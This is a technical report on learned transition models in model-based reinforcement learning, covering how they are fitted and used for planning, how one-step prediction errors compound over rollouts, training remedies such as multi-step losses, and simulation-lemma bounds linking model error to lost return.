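# How errors in learned transition models affect planning and the inference of goals

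## What a learned transition model is and how it is used

A transition model predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Control engineers also call it a dynamics model, and machine learning researchers now often call it a world model. A learned transition model bases its predictions on recorded experience, whereas an older kind uses equations of motion derived by hand. Programs mainly use the model to look ahead. They can test thousands of actions on it before moving a motor, then take the one with the best predicted outcome. Researchers usually train and evaluate the model by its average prediction error, although they want it to lead to good decisions.

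The standard teaching example is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. The action is a push on the cart, applied, say, ten times a second. If the motion is partly random, or if the state omits something that affects it, such as a draught or a worn bearing, the model gives a probability distribution over next states instead of a single next state.

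A reward scores each step. Here it could be 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and 0 once it has fallen. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the return is 20 if the pole never falls and about 8 if it falls after ten steps. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step, so 0.95 at ten steps a second means looking about two seconds ahead. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. Control engineers tend to write costs to minimise where reinforcement learning researchers write rewards to maximise, but the two differ only in sign.

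### Fitting the model

The raw material is a list of transitions (s, a, s′): a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. Learning from them is ordinary supervised learning, as Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field. When there are only a few possible states, counting is enough: the model's probability for s′ is the fraction of times that s′ followed s and a. The cart has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to generalise between them. A deterministic network f outputs one next state, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average squared error over the N recorded transitions:

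(1/N) Σ ‖f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − sᵢ′‖²

A probabilistic network outputs a distribution, commonly a Gaussian with a mean and a spread σ. Training reduces the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gave high probability to what happened. For a single number, this loss is log σ + (error)²/2σ², plus a constant. If the network misses the pole's angle by half a degree, the loss without the constant is −0.19 if it predicted a spread of 0.5 degrees and 10.2 if it predicted 0.1. The loss therefore penalizes overconfidence as well as error. When σ is fixed, minimizing it is the same as minimizing squared error.

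The engineer validates the network by measuring its loss on transitions held out of training, which tests whether it has learned more than the training examples. The held-out transitions normally come from the same recordings as the training data, so a low validation loss is mainly evidence about states like the recorded ones.

How much that matters depends on the recordings, and the way they are collected has changed. Control engineers have long fitted models to data, which they call system identification. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) describe what this tradition assumed. The engineer designs test inputs that drive the system through its whole range of states and actions, has practically unlimited data, and gets one global model that works for any later task. The model is typically analytic. For the cart, it could be known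 equations with a few unknown constants, such as the masses and the friction in the hinge. Once those constants are right, the model is right at every angle.

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program also fits a model to data, then uses it to find good behaviour, but without most of those assumptions. To limit trials on the real system, the program collects data from its own attempts at one task, so the data cluster around the paths that lead to that task's goal. The models are flexible neural networks, so fitting the data at a tilt of 2 degrees does little to constrain the prediction at 40. Lambert and colleagues trained cart-pole models on data of this kind and tested them on a grid of points across the full range of states and actions. The error on this grid soon began to grow as training continued. They add that this need not hurt performance immediately, because models are seldom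 tested away from the task they were learned on.

A large dataset can still cover a narrow range of behavior. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained *LeWorldModel*, a model that learns from camera images, on 10,000 episodes of a dot navigating between two rooms. All of the roughly 920,000 steps came from a single noisy rule that moves the dot straight to the door and then straight to the target.

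LeWorldModel is a latent world model, which means it predicts a learned representation of the next image. An encoder turns each image into a short vector z, and a predictor takes that vector and an action and outputs a prediction of the next image's vector. The prediction loss is again a squared error, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², where ẑ is the prediction and z the encoding of the real next image. Since training also changes the encoder, the loss can fall to zero if the encoder maps every image to the same vector, even though the model has then learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second loss term that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian spread in all directions. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, instead keep a pretrained image encoder fixed and train only the predictor.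 In both cases the error is no longer in metres or degrees, so it is hard to tell from the number alone whether it is small.

### Searching for actions, training a policy, inferring a goal

A planner uses the model to predict the result of a first action from the current state, then the result of a second action from that predicted state, and so on for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The resulting chain of predictions is called a rollout. The planner scores each rollout by its predicted rewards or, in LeWorldModel, by the squared distance between the last predicted vector and the encoded image of the goal. Planners differ in how they search for the action sequence with the best score.

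The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws many action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scores each with a rollout, keeps the best few, refits the Gaussian to those, and draws again. Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round and keep 30. They run 10 rounds on most tasks and up to 30 on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. At their horizon of five, one Push-T plan can take 45,000 predictions.

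Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also scores a batch of random sequences, but it averages all of them, with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises. In *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026), a rollout of cost J gets a weight proportional to exp(−(J − J_min)/β), where J_min is the lowest cost in the batch and β is a tuning constant. At β = 1, three rollouts with costs of 1, 2 and 3 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. MPPI, as described in *ProxPI* (2026), needs no derivatives of the dynamics or the cost, and neither does CEM.

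Gradient-based planning uses the model's derivatives. Because a neural network is differentiable, a program can calculate how the predicted distance to the goal would change with each action, adjust the whole action sequence slightly to reduce that distance, and repeat. This takes far fewer rollouts than CEM, but it relies on the derivatives being well behaved. Agrawal and colleagues note that training a model to predict the next state gives no particular reason for them to be.

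Model predictive control (MPC) runs any of these planners in a loop. The program plans over the full horizon, executes only the first action or first few, observes the state the system has actually reached, and plans again. How often it replans varies a good deal. Maes and colleagues execute all five planned steps before replanning. Each step is a block of five actions, so a 50-action episode of their two-room task allows two plans. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), the planner executes one control step per plan and plans up to 100 times per episode.

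Open-loop control executes a fixed sequence of actions without observing the results, while closed-loop control chooses each action based on the state actually reached. MPC is a compromise because it observes the state and replans often, but makes each plan as if it would not observe the state again. Murphy gives a small example in which planning this way loses reward even with a perfect model. Going down gives a certain reward of 20. Going up leads to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, one move gives 30 and the other gives nothing, but the better move depends on the state. Any fixed plan that begins with up averages 15, so an open-loop planner goes down and gets 20. A closed-loop planner goes up, observes which state it has reached, and gets 30 every time. Replanning after the first move, as MPC does, doesn't help because the planner has already gone down.

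Searching afresh at every step is slow, and the alternative is to train a policy on rollouts in advance. In Dyna, a scheme that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, a program takes real steps, which update both the model and the policy, and between them runs imagined steps from states it has already visited, which update only the policy. The Dreamer systems train their policies on rollouts in a latent space. According to Murphy, the model in the fourth version learned from 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, and its policy, after a start by imitation, then improved purely on imagined play. A finished policy runs without the model, but the model's mistakes have by then shaped it. (Moerland and colleagues keep the term model-based reinforcement learning for methods that store a policy or value function in this way. Lambert and colleagues use it for CEM planners as well.)

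The same model can also help to explain someone else's behaviour. An observer watching a person push the cart can infer the person's goal by asking which goal would make those pushes sensible. This method is called inverse planning. The answer depends on what the observer thinks the pushes do. If the pole leans right and the person pushes right, an observer who knows that this brings the cart back under the pole will conclude that the person wants the pole upright, while one who has the effect backwards will conclude that the person wants it to fall.

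### Prediction error and lost return

This report distinguishes one-step error from rollout error. One-step error is the average difference between the model's prediction of the next state and the recorded next state, when each prediction starts from a true state in the data. Training reduces this error. Rollout error is the distance between the state that a rollout predicts after a given number of steps and the state the system actually reaches under the same actions. It varies with the horizon and the actions, so measuring it on old recordings gives the error only for the recorded actions, which may be very different from the ones a planner would choose.

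The measure that ultimately matters is the loss in true return, meaning how much worse the real system does under the behaviour picked with the model than under the best behaviour available. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes this loss for a cost-minimising planner as D(û) − D(u*), where D is the true cost of a plan, û is the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and u* is the plan with the lowest true cost. Neither term appears in the regression loss, a gap known as objective mismatch. Since u* is rarely known, experimenters usually report the reward or the success rate instead. The planner may also cause some of any shortfall, because CEM can settle on a plan that does not have the lowest predicted cost. Where a simulator allows it, running the same planner on the true dynamics separates planner error from model error.

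How much reward a planner loses to a model error depends on the task as well as the size of the error. Suppose that a push of size a, at most 1, moves a cart a metres along a track, while the model predicts 1.02a metres. The one-step error is never more than 2 centimetres. If the task is to stop at a mark 10 metres away after ten steps, the planner chooses pushes that add up to about 9.80, and the cart stops about 20 centimetres short. It still earns the full reward if anywhere within half a metre of the mark will do, but it earns nothing if it has to touch a charging contact 10 centimetres wide. If the task is instead to get as far down the track as possible, the best plan is full force at every step, and the planner would choose it even if the model overstated the effect of each push by half.

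*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on the two-room task, suggests that a small one-step error does not always guarantee a small loss in return. It compares three checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, whose one-step errors span a factor of seven. Planning worked better with the more accurate checkpoints when the goal was near, but the two most accurate ones did worse than random actions when it was farther away. At that distance, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out one-step error would have meant choosing the worst of the three.

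## How a one-step error grows when predictions are chained

After the first step of a rollout, each prediction starts from the model's previous output, which is already slightly wrong. The error after each of these steps therefore combines the new error the model has just added with the earlier error, which the step may have shrunk, left unchanged or magnified.

### The recursion

Let sₖ be the true state after k steps, ŝₖ the predicted one, and eₖ the distance between them. Both trajectories start from the same state, so e₀ = 0. Suppose that the model f̂ is never wrong by more than ε when it starts from a true state. Suppose also that, for any action, it never puts two states more than L times as far apart as they were before. The smallest L for which this holds is the model's Lipschitz constant. To bound the next error, compare both trajectories with an intermediate point, the state that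 the model would have predicted from the true sₖ. With f for the true dynamics:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝₖ, aₖ) − f̂(sₖ, aₖ)‖ + ‖f̂(sₖ, aₖ) − f(sₖ, aₖ)‖ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

The error is thus at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps:

e_H ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is just εH. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the same derivation for latent world models, where the distances are between encoded vectors. For a one-step error of 0.01, the formula gives these limits:

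| Largest possible error after | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 steps | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 steps | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

A function with L below 1 is a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together. Earlier errors shrink as new ones are added, so the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here, however long the rollout. At L = 1 the errors simply add up. Above 1, errors grow at each step, so the earliest ones contribute the most. In the 50-step rollout at L = 1.1, the first step's error has grown to about 1.07 by the end, while the last step contributes 0.01. Testing a model over only ten steps will hardly show which of these cases applies.

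How much a more accurate model helps also depends on L. Suppose a planner can tolerate an error of 0.5. At L = 1, halving the one-step error doubles the usable rollout from 50 steps to 100. At L = 1.1, the same improvement extends it from 18 steps to 25.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a more general version for models that predict distributions. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It also shows that L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the true system's. Using the true system's constant changes the intermediate point to the state that the real system would reach from ŝₖ, so ε must then cover the model's error at predicted states as well. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound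 in this form and requires ε to hold at every state the rollouts visit, which is a strong requirement because there are no recordings from most of those states.

The formula gives the worst case, in which every new error points in the most damaging direction. Some systems reach it. For example, if the true transition is s′ = 1.1s and the model predicts 1.1s + 0.01, the error after 50 steps is about 11.6. More often, errors point in different directions and partly cancel.

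### Stable and unstable systems

In a linear system, s′ = As + Ba, a small deviation d in the state becomes Ad after one step and A²d after two. The eigenvalues of A, which control engineers call the system's poles, determine the deviation's long-run behaviour. If they are all smaller than 1 in absolute value, the deviation dies out and the system is stable. If one is larger than 1 in absolute value, almost any deviation eventually grows by that factor at every step. For example, a light rod one metre long with a weight at its tip, balanced upright and left alone, has an eigenvalue of about 1.37 at ten steps a second, so a small error in the angle can grow more than twentyfold in one second. If the rod hangs down and there is some friction, the same error fades.

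A system can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 even when its poles are stable, because the constant measures the largest growth possible in a single step and the poles describe long-run behavior. Consider x′ = 0.5x + y and y′ = 0.5y, where both poles are 0.5. A deviation of (0, 1) grows to (1, 0.5), then shrinks to (1, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.125). The Lipschitz constant is about 1.21, so the recursion gives an error bound that grows exponentially, although the real error levels off.

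In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured how these errors grow in neural network models. They built linear systems with three state variables, setting all three poles to a chosen value and picking the other coefficients at random. They then applied random actions and a little noise. They trained one-step models on 100 trajectories and tested rollouts on another 100. They scaled the state variables to run from 0 to 1, so a squared error of 1 means a prediction is wrong by the variable's whole range.

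In the stable systems, the error rose for a few steps and then levelled off. Systems with poles below 0.25 gave nearly identical curves. As the poles approached 1, the predictions deteriorated quickly, and beyond 1 they diverged so fast that the team could not plot them. Extra noise raised the error without making it diverge faster. Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 did not speed up the growth either, as long as the team limited the size of the entries in each row of A. When they removed that limit, the error compounded rapidly even though the poles stayed at 0.5, which is the same effect as in the x and y example on a larger scale.

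The team redrew the effect of the actions for every trajectory, so no single model could have learned it. When they switched the actions off, the error fell about a hundredfold. Better training therefore could not have removed much of the error at the plateau. But the experiment was about the shape of the curves, which stayed similar without the actions.

Lambert and colleagues then tested models on three simulated robots: the cart-pole, a quadrotor that has to hover, and the reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a random point. They compared single deterministic networks with ensembles of probabilistic ones, and predicting the next state with predicting the change in state. The ranking of the models differed from robot to robot. On the linear systems, changing the networks' depth, width and training set size made little difference. The team concludes that the system's dynamics often matter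 much more than the choice of model. The linear experiments support this well because they varied only the systems' poles. The robots are weaker evidence, since they also differ in noise, number of state variables and simulator.

Lambert and colleagues note that the error usually plateaued only after the predictions had become useless for control. A model that always predicts zero competed strongly by their measure, although no planner could use it. On recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor, models for the lower of two control frequencies predicted better, even though each step covered more time.

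### Predicted states that never occur

Even in a stable system, bounding the accumulated error requires a limit on the model's error at predicted states. Ordinary training doesn't provide one, because the loss is computed only on recorded states. A small error can take the rollout to a state that isn't in the recordings, or that couldn't exist, where the model's next error can be any size.

*Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) shows how a one-step error grows in Mini-Golf, a game on a screen of 20 by 3 black or white pixels. The player must time a hit so that the ball knocks down a wall, bounces back, bounces off the left edge and crosses a pit while a sliding cover is over it. Talvitie's model predicted each pixel from the 7-by-3 patch around it in the last two images. A patch nine pixels wide would have been enough for perfect predictions. A seven-pixel patch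 centered beside the ball does not show whether there is a wall on the ball's far side, so the model gives some probability to a bounce that does not happen. Sooner or later a rollout contains a stray black pixel. The game never produces such an image, so the model has not learned what should follow it. More stray pixels appear around the first and soon fill the picture with noise.

A planner using this model did no better than choosing at random. Talvitie got near-perfect play from models with the same narrow patches by changing only the training data, even though these models' one-step predictions were no more accurate.

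*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives a second example, in which the player of a shooting game fires at three targets with moving bullseyes. The model predicts from a single image, which does not show which way a bullseye is moving. It can predict everything else perfectly, and the player can score without hitting a bullseye. But the model with the lowest possible one-step error was useless for planning. Its errors in predicting the bullseyes produced impossible images, and within a few more steps its rollouts lost the targets too.

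Contact between objects often starts this kind of failure. Suppose a ball rolls 10 centimetres a step and just clips the end of a wall, but the model places it a centimetre to one side. The real ball bounces back while the predicted ball rolls past, and ten steps later they are about two metres apart. An arbitrarily small initial error can have the same effect, so no finite Lipschitz constant describes the system at that point, and the recursion gives no upper bound on the error. A neural network has to approximate the jump with a very steep slope, which means a very large L. If the network minimises squared error and its input doesn't determine whether the ball will bounce, it can predict an outcome that never happens. When velocities of +10 and −10 are equally likely, its best prediction is 0, which leaves the ball stopped in front of the wall.

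Some jumps come only from how engineers encode the state. Angles of 359 degrees and 1 degree are 2 degrees apart, but their numerical values differ by 358. When Lambert and colleagues replaced each joint angle of the reacher with its sine and cosine, which have no such jump, predictions improved clearly both at horizons under 50 steps and where the error levelled off.

### Training on the model's own predictions

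Short rollouts limit how much the error can grow, but they may end before the predicted states get close to the goal. When the planner in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* had to work from its own predicted states throughout, it succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts and 36% with thirty-step rollouts. Researchers have therefore tried to make the error grow more slowly over a rollout.

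Limiting the model's Lipschitz constant during training can slow the growth of prediction errors, and Asadi and colleagues found that it helped in their experiments. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that choosing the constant involves a trade-off. If the real system multiplies a deviation by 1.1 at each step, a model that can multiply it by at most 0.9 will fit the system badly from the first step.

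A more common remedy is to train on the kind of input that a rollout produces. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced a method for this, Data as Demonstrator. It fits a one-step model as usual, then runs the model from the start of each recorded trajectory. It pairs each predicted state with the recorded state at the next time step, adds these pairs to the training data, and refits the model. After several rounds, it keeps the model that predicts best on held-out trajectories. The extra examples train the model to return to the recorded path after an error, and require no new trials on the real system.

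*Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, a follow-up by Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, applied the method to linear models of a toy slot car going round a track. On one recording, standard fitting produced a model whose largest pole was 1.0122, enough to multiply a deviation by about 38 over 300 steps. The method lowered the pole to 0.9986, which shrinks a deviation by about a third over the same number of steps. The typical error fell from 0.54 of the track to 0.03 at a horizon of 300 steps, but only from 0.0125 to 0.0120 at 50 steps. Gains on a second recording were much smaller, and at some horizons the standard model was better. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control*, by Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues (2016), extended the method to systems under control, including physical robots.

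Talvitie's solution to the Mini-Golf problem, hallucinated replay, works similarly. It replaces an image in the recorded history with one sampled from the model and keeps the real next image as the target. The model still occasionally produced a stray black pixel, but it had learned to predict that lone black pixels turn white.

This training can also teach the model false transitions, because the recorded next state is not the one the real system would reach from the predicted state. If the prediction puts the cart ten centimetres too far left, the example teaches the model that carts jump ten centimetres to the right. The problem is worse in random systems. Talvitie considers a coin that lands heads or tails and then stays put. If it is tossed once in the game and once in a perfect model, the results differ half the time. When the game's coin lands heads and the model's lands tails, the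 method penalises the model for correctly predicting that tails will remain tails. Most of Talvitie's analysis therefore assumes a deterministic world.

Long training rollouts create another problem, because each correction changes the model and therefore the inputs it will train on next. In a version of the shooting game with fixed bullseyes, which the model could in principle predict perfectly, Talvitie let the training rollouts grow to 15 steps. Performance rose at first and then collapsed. When a rollout that has lost its targets is paired with a real image that contains them, the model is trained to predict that targets appear from nowhere. Shorter training rollouts did better. Using a separate model for each step avoids this feedback but requires training many more models.

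### Losses over several steps

The alternative is to train the model on its total error over a rollout. The program runs the model for N steps, adds up the squared differences between the predicted and recorded states, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum. Data as Demonstrator treats each predicted state as a fixed input, but this method can also calculate how early predictions affected later ones, so it can change an early step to improve a late one.

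Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues explain why engineers long avoided training on the multi-step loss. For a linear model, the best one-step fit has a simple formula. The best multi-step fit does not, because the prediction after t steps contains the matrix power Aᵗ, and an optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution. In a neural network, the derivatives can also shrink exponentially as they pass back through the chain of predictions. Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues took an intermediate approach in *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (2019). They used a recurrent network to condense the predicted and real trajectories into one vector each and penalised the distance between the two vectors, so the model did not have to match every state.

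Multi-step losses are now common in latent world models. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a rollout loss to the usual one-step loss, and *Progress-JEPA* (2026) trains on five-step rollouts, matching its planner's horizon. *SkipWorld* (2026), a system for visual navigation, trains on rollouts in which each predicted vector pushes the oldest one out of the model's context, as in planning. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) uses the longest rollouts, increasing them from 8 steps to 16 and then 32 during training. True states never replace predicted ones within a rollout, and gradients pass through all of its steps.

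*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) measured how the length of the training rollout affects planning. With goals 100 steps away, planning succeeded 32% of the time after one-step training, 69% after training with 5-step rollouts, and 37% with 10-step rollouts. These are averages over three planning runs, without error bars, so the exact peak is uncertain, but the drop from 69% to 37% is large. This drop resembles the collapse that Talvitie saw with long training rollouts, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same. The best settings in that study also gave later steps less weight in the loss.

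Other recent methods keep the chain of predictions short or apply the loss at its end. *CARE-WM* (2026) mixes the model's own predictions into its training inputs without increasing the number of steps the loss covers. On four tasks, its rollout error was lower at every horizon tested. It also planned better on five tasks, but a second component, which brings the planning cost closer to real progress, may account for part of that improvement. *FeelWorld* (2026), which predicts touch as well as images, trains on rollouts and adds random noise to their inputs, about as large as the errors expected in use. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), the model generates a four-step rollout and then makes one final pass with that rollout as context. The loss compares the output of that pass with the recording.

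A loss on the final prediction makes sense because many planners, including LeWorldModel's, score only that prediction. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) points out that a one-step model still has to generate every state before it, which takes time and can amplify errors. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) includes a loss term for the distance between the final prediction and the goal, but also keeps a loss on all the earlier states. The transition model is frozen, so this training cannot correct its errors. It can only teach a separate component to choose subgoals for which the frozen model predicts well.

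### Predicting a distant state directly

A model can also avoid chaining by predicting the state after h steps directly from the current state and the next h actions, as in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019). It never takes a predicted state as input, so errors don't compound and the model never has to process an impossible predicted image.

Predicting many steps ahead directly avoids chaining, but it is a harder learning problem. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this difficulty for linear systems with a separate predictor for each step of the horizon. For a cart-pole with four state variables and one action, a linear one-step model has 20 coefficients, while the paper's direct version for 50 steps has 10,800 to estimate from the same recordings.

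Somalwar and colleagues proved that when the model sees the full state, so that a linear one-step model can be exactly right, chaining that model gives the lowest error as the data grow. All the errors shrink in proportion to 1/N for N data points, but the part of the direct predictor's error that comes from the actions has an extra factor of the horizon. Training a one-step model with a multi-step loss also gives higher error than plain one-step training here, and often worse control. When the observations leave out part of the state, the one-step model is wrong however much data it gets, and direct prediction can be much more accurate. The shooting game's observations are incomplete in this way, because one image does not show which way the bullseyes are moving.

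The theory assumes a stable system, so it does not cover the upright pole or other systems where errors grow exponentially. Chaining also does the least damage in stable systems. The evidence for neural networks is experimental. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) presents a world model based on diffusion, which generates a whole sequence of future states at once from random noise. Policies trained with it scored 44% higher on a standard collection of recorded control data than policies trained with one-step models. The proposed explanation is that the model predicts the whole sequence at once and that diffusion models are more flexible, but the comparison does not separate these two factors.

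## From transition error to error in a plan's predicted value

A planner compares plans by their predicted returns, so an error in a predicted state affects the choice of plan only by changing those returns. The simulation lemma is the standard link between state errors and return errors. It relates a policy's value in the model to its value in the real system.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version of the lemma for an algorithm that explores an unknown system with finitely many states. The algorithm counts its visits to each state and treats the state as known once its estimates of the transition probabilities there are accurate enough to plan with. By the lemma, T-step returns are right to within ε if every transition probability is right to within about (ε/NTG)², ignoring constants, where N is the number of states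 and G is the largest possible return. With ten times as many states, this condition requires the probabilities to be a hundred times as accurate, so it is no use for a cart whose position can take infinitely many values. Later versions remove N by measuring the error of the whole next-state distribution at once.

### The simulation lemma as an equation

Fix a policy. Let V(s) be its true value from state s and V̂(s) its value in the model, and suppose that the model has the rewards right. Each value is the first reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

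V(s) = r(s) + γ·E[V(s′)], with s′ from the real system

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ·E[V̂(s′)], with s′ from the model

Now subtract the second line from the first, and also add and subtract the average of V̂ over the real next states. The result is

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·g(s) + γ·E[V(s′) − V̂(s′)], with s′ from the real system

Here g(s) is the gap in next-state value: the average of V̂ over the real next states minus its average over the predicted ones. The last term is the original difference again, one step later, at the state the real system has reached. Applying the same formula to it repeatedly gives

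V(s₀) − V̂(s₀) = γ·E[g(s₀) + γg(s₁) + γ²g(s₂) + …]

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the value error is γ/(1 − γ) times the average gap over the states the policy visits in the real system, with earlier visits counting for more. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) states the lemma in this form. Because the lemma is an equation, it also shows when transition errors do no harm. Gaps of opposite sign cancel, and a wrong prediction adds no value error if the predicted state has the same value as the real one.

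Suppose a policy keeps the cart's pole up forever, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. Its true value is 100. If the model wrongly gives the pole a 1% chance of falling at every step, after which the rewards are 0, then V̂ = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V̂, so the policy's value in the model is about 50.25. The real next state always has the pole up, so it is worth 50.25 in the model, while the model's own average over next states is 1% lower. The gap is about 0.5025 at every step. Multiplying it by γ/(1 − γ) = 99 gives 49.75, the difference between 100 and 50.25.

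Jamieson, in a lecture for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives a version that swaps the roles of the model and the real system. It measures the gap with the true values V and averages it over the states the policy visits in the model. Each version contains one quantity that an engineer can compute from the model and one that requires the real system.

### Misplaced probability

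To turn the equation into a bound, researchers usually measure the model's one-step error by total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones, which equals the amount of probability that would have to be moved to make the two distributions match. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the pole example it is 0.01 at every step.

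Moving an amount δ of probability changes the average of V̂ by at most δ times the range of V̂. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this change is at most δ/(1 − γ) and the value error is at most γδ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the value error is 99. Since no return can exceed 100, the bound barely limits the error, even though the model misplaces only 1% of the probability.

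Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound counts the same probability more than once. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the total at every step, which makes 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200. But probability that has already gone astray can't go astray again. After one step, the real and predicted distributions still share at least 0.99 of their probability, after two steps 0.99², and after t steps (1 − δ)ᵗ. In this case the shared part is still at least 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200. Only the rest can earn different rewards, and the difference is at most 1 per step. Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, gives

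|V − V̂| ≤ Σ γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the new bound is 49.75. The value error in the pole example is exactly 49.75, so no smaller bound can hold in general. Lobel and Parr use a similar two-state example to prove that the bound is tight. They interpret the model's error as extra discounting. Discounting by γ = 0.99 already implies a 1% chance of ending at each step, and the false chance of falling adds almost another 1%. This roughly halves the expected duration.

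| Probability misplaced per step (γ = 0.99) | Old bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The old formula is the linear approximation to the new one near zero error, so the two agree in the first row. They also nearly agree for short plans. Lobel and Parr give a version for a fixed number of undiscounted steps. With 1% of the probability misplaced per step, the old and new limits are 0.100 and 0.099 for a 5-step plan, and 12.3 and 10.5 for a 50-step plan. The correction therefore matters most for policies that must run for many steps.

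### The loss from planning in the model

So far the policy has been fixed. A planner instead picks the policy that looks best in the model, which can cost it true return. Call the truly best policy π* and the model's favourite π̂. The loss splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest value in the model. Each of the other two is the value error of a single policy, so the loss is at most twice the worst value error. Suppose the model's estimate of a policy's value can be off by up to 10. It may then value a policy worth 80 at 70 and one worth 61 at 71, in which case the planner picks the second and loses 19.

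The loss gets close to the limit only when the model underestimates the value of the best policy and overestimates the value of the chosen one. If its error is the same for every policy, the ranking stays correct and there is no loss. If the planner fails to find the policy with the highest predicted value, as can happen with CEM, the middle bracket may be positive, which would add to the loss.

With 1% of probability misplaced per step and γ = 0.99, doubling the tight bound allows a loss of up to 99.5 out of 100, so it guarantees little. With 0.1% misplaced, the loss is at most about 18. Both figures assume that the one-step error is this small in every state and action that either policy reaches. Whether it is depends on coverage, meaning how well the training data represent those states and actions.

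### Jiang's puzzle

Jiang starts from a conflict between theory and practice. In the simulation lemma, the one-step error is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Almost every method that learns from single transitions has at least this much error growth. Model-free methods, which learn a policy or value function without predicting next states, often do worse when they search for a good policy, with a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 that is 10,000 instead of 100. Yet practitioners report that errors compound much more in model-based methods. (When rewards are limited per step, the range of the values contributes another 1/(1 − γ) to the bound. Jiang treats it as the scale of the return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which calls "horizon-squared compounding error" a major issue, probably counts both factors.)

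Other theory is even more favourable to models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, analyse a standard method that fits a model by maximum likelihood and then plans in it, optimistically while still collecting data or pessimistically when the data are fixed. They prove a bound on lost return that grows at most logarithmically with the horizon, and doesn't grow at all when the data are fixed and the set of candidate models is finite. The assumptions are substantial, though. The total reward of a trajectory must lie between 0 and 1, the true dynamics must be among the candidates and stay the same at every step, and fixed data must cover a good policy.

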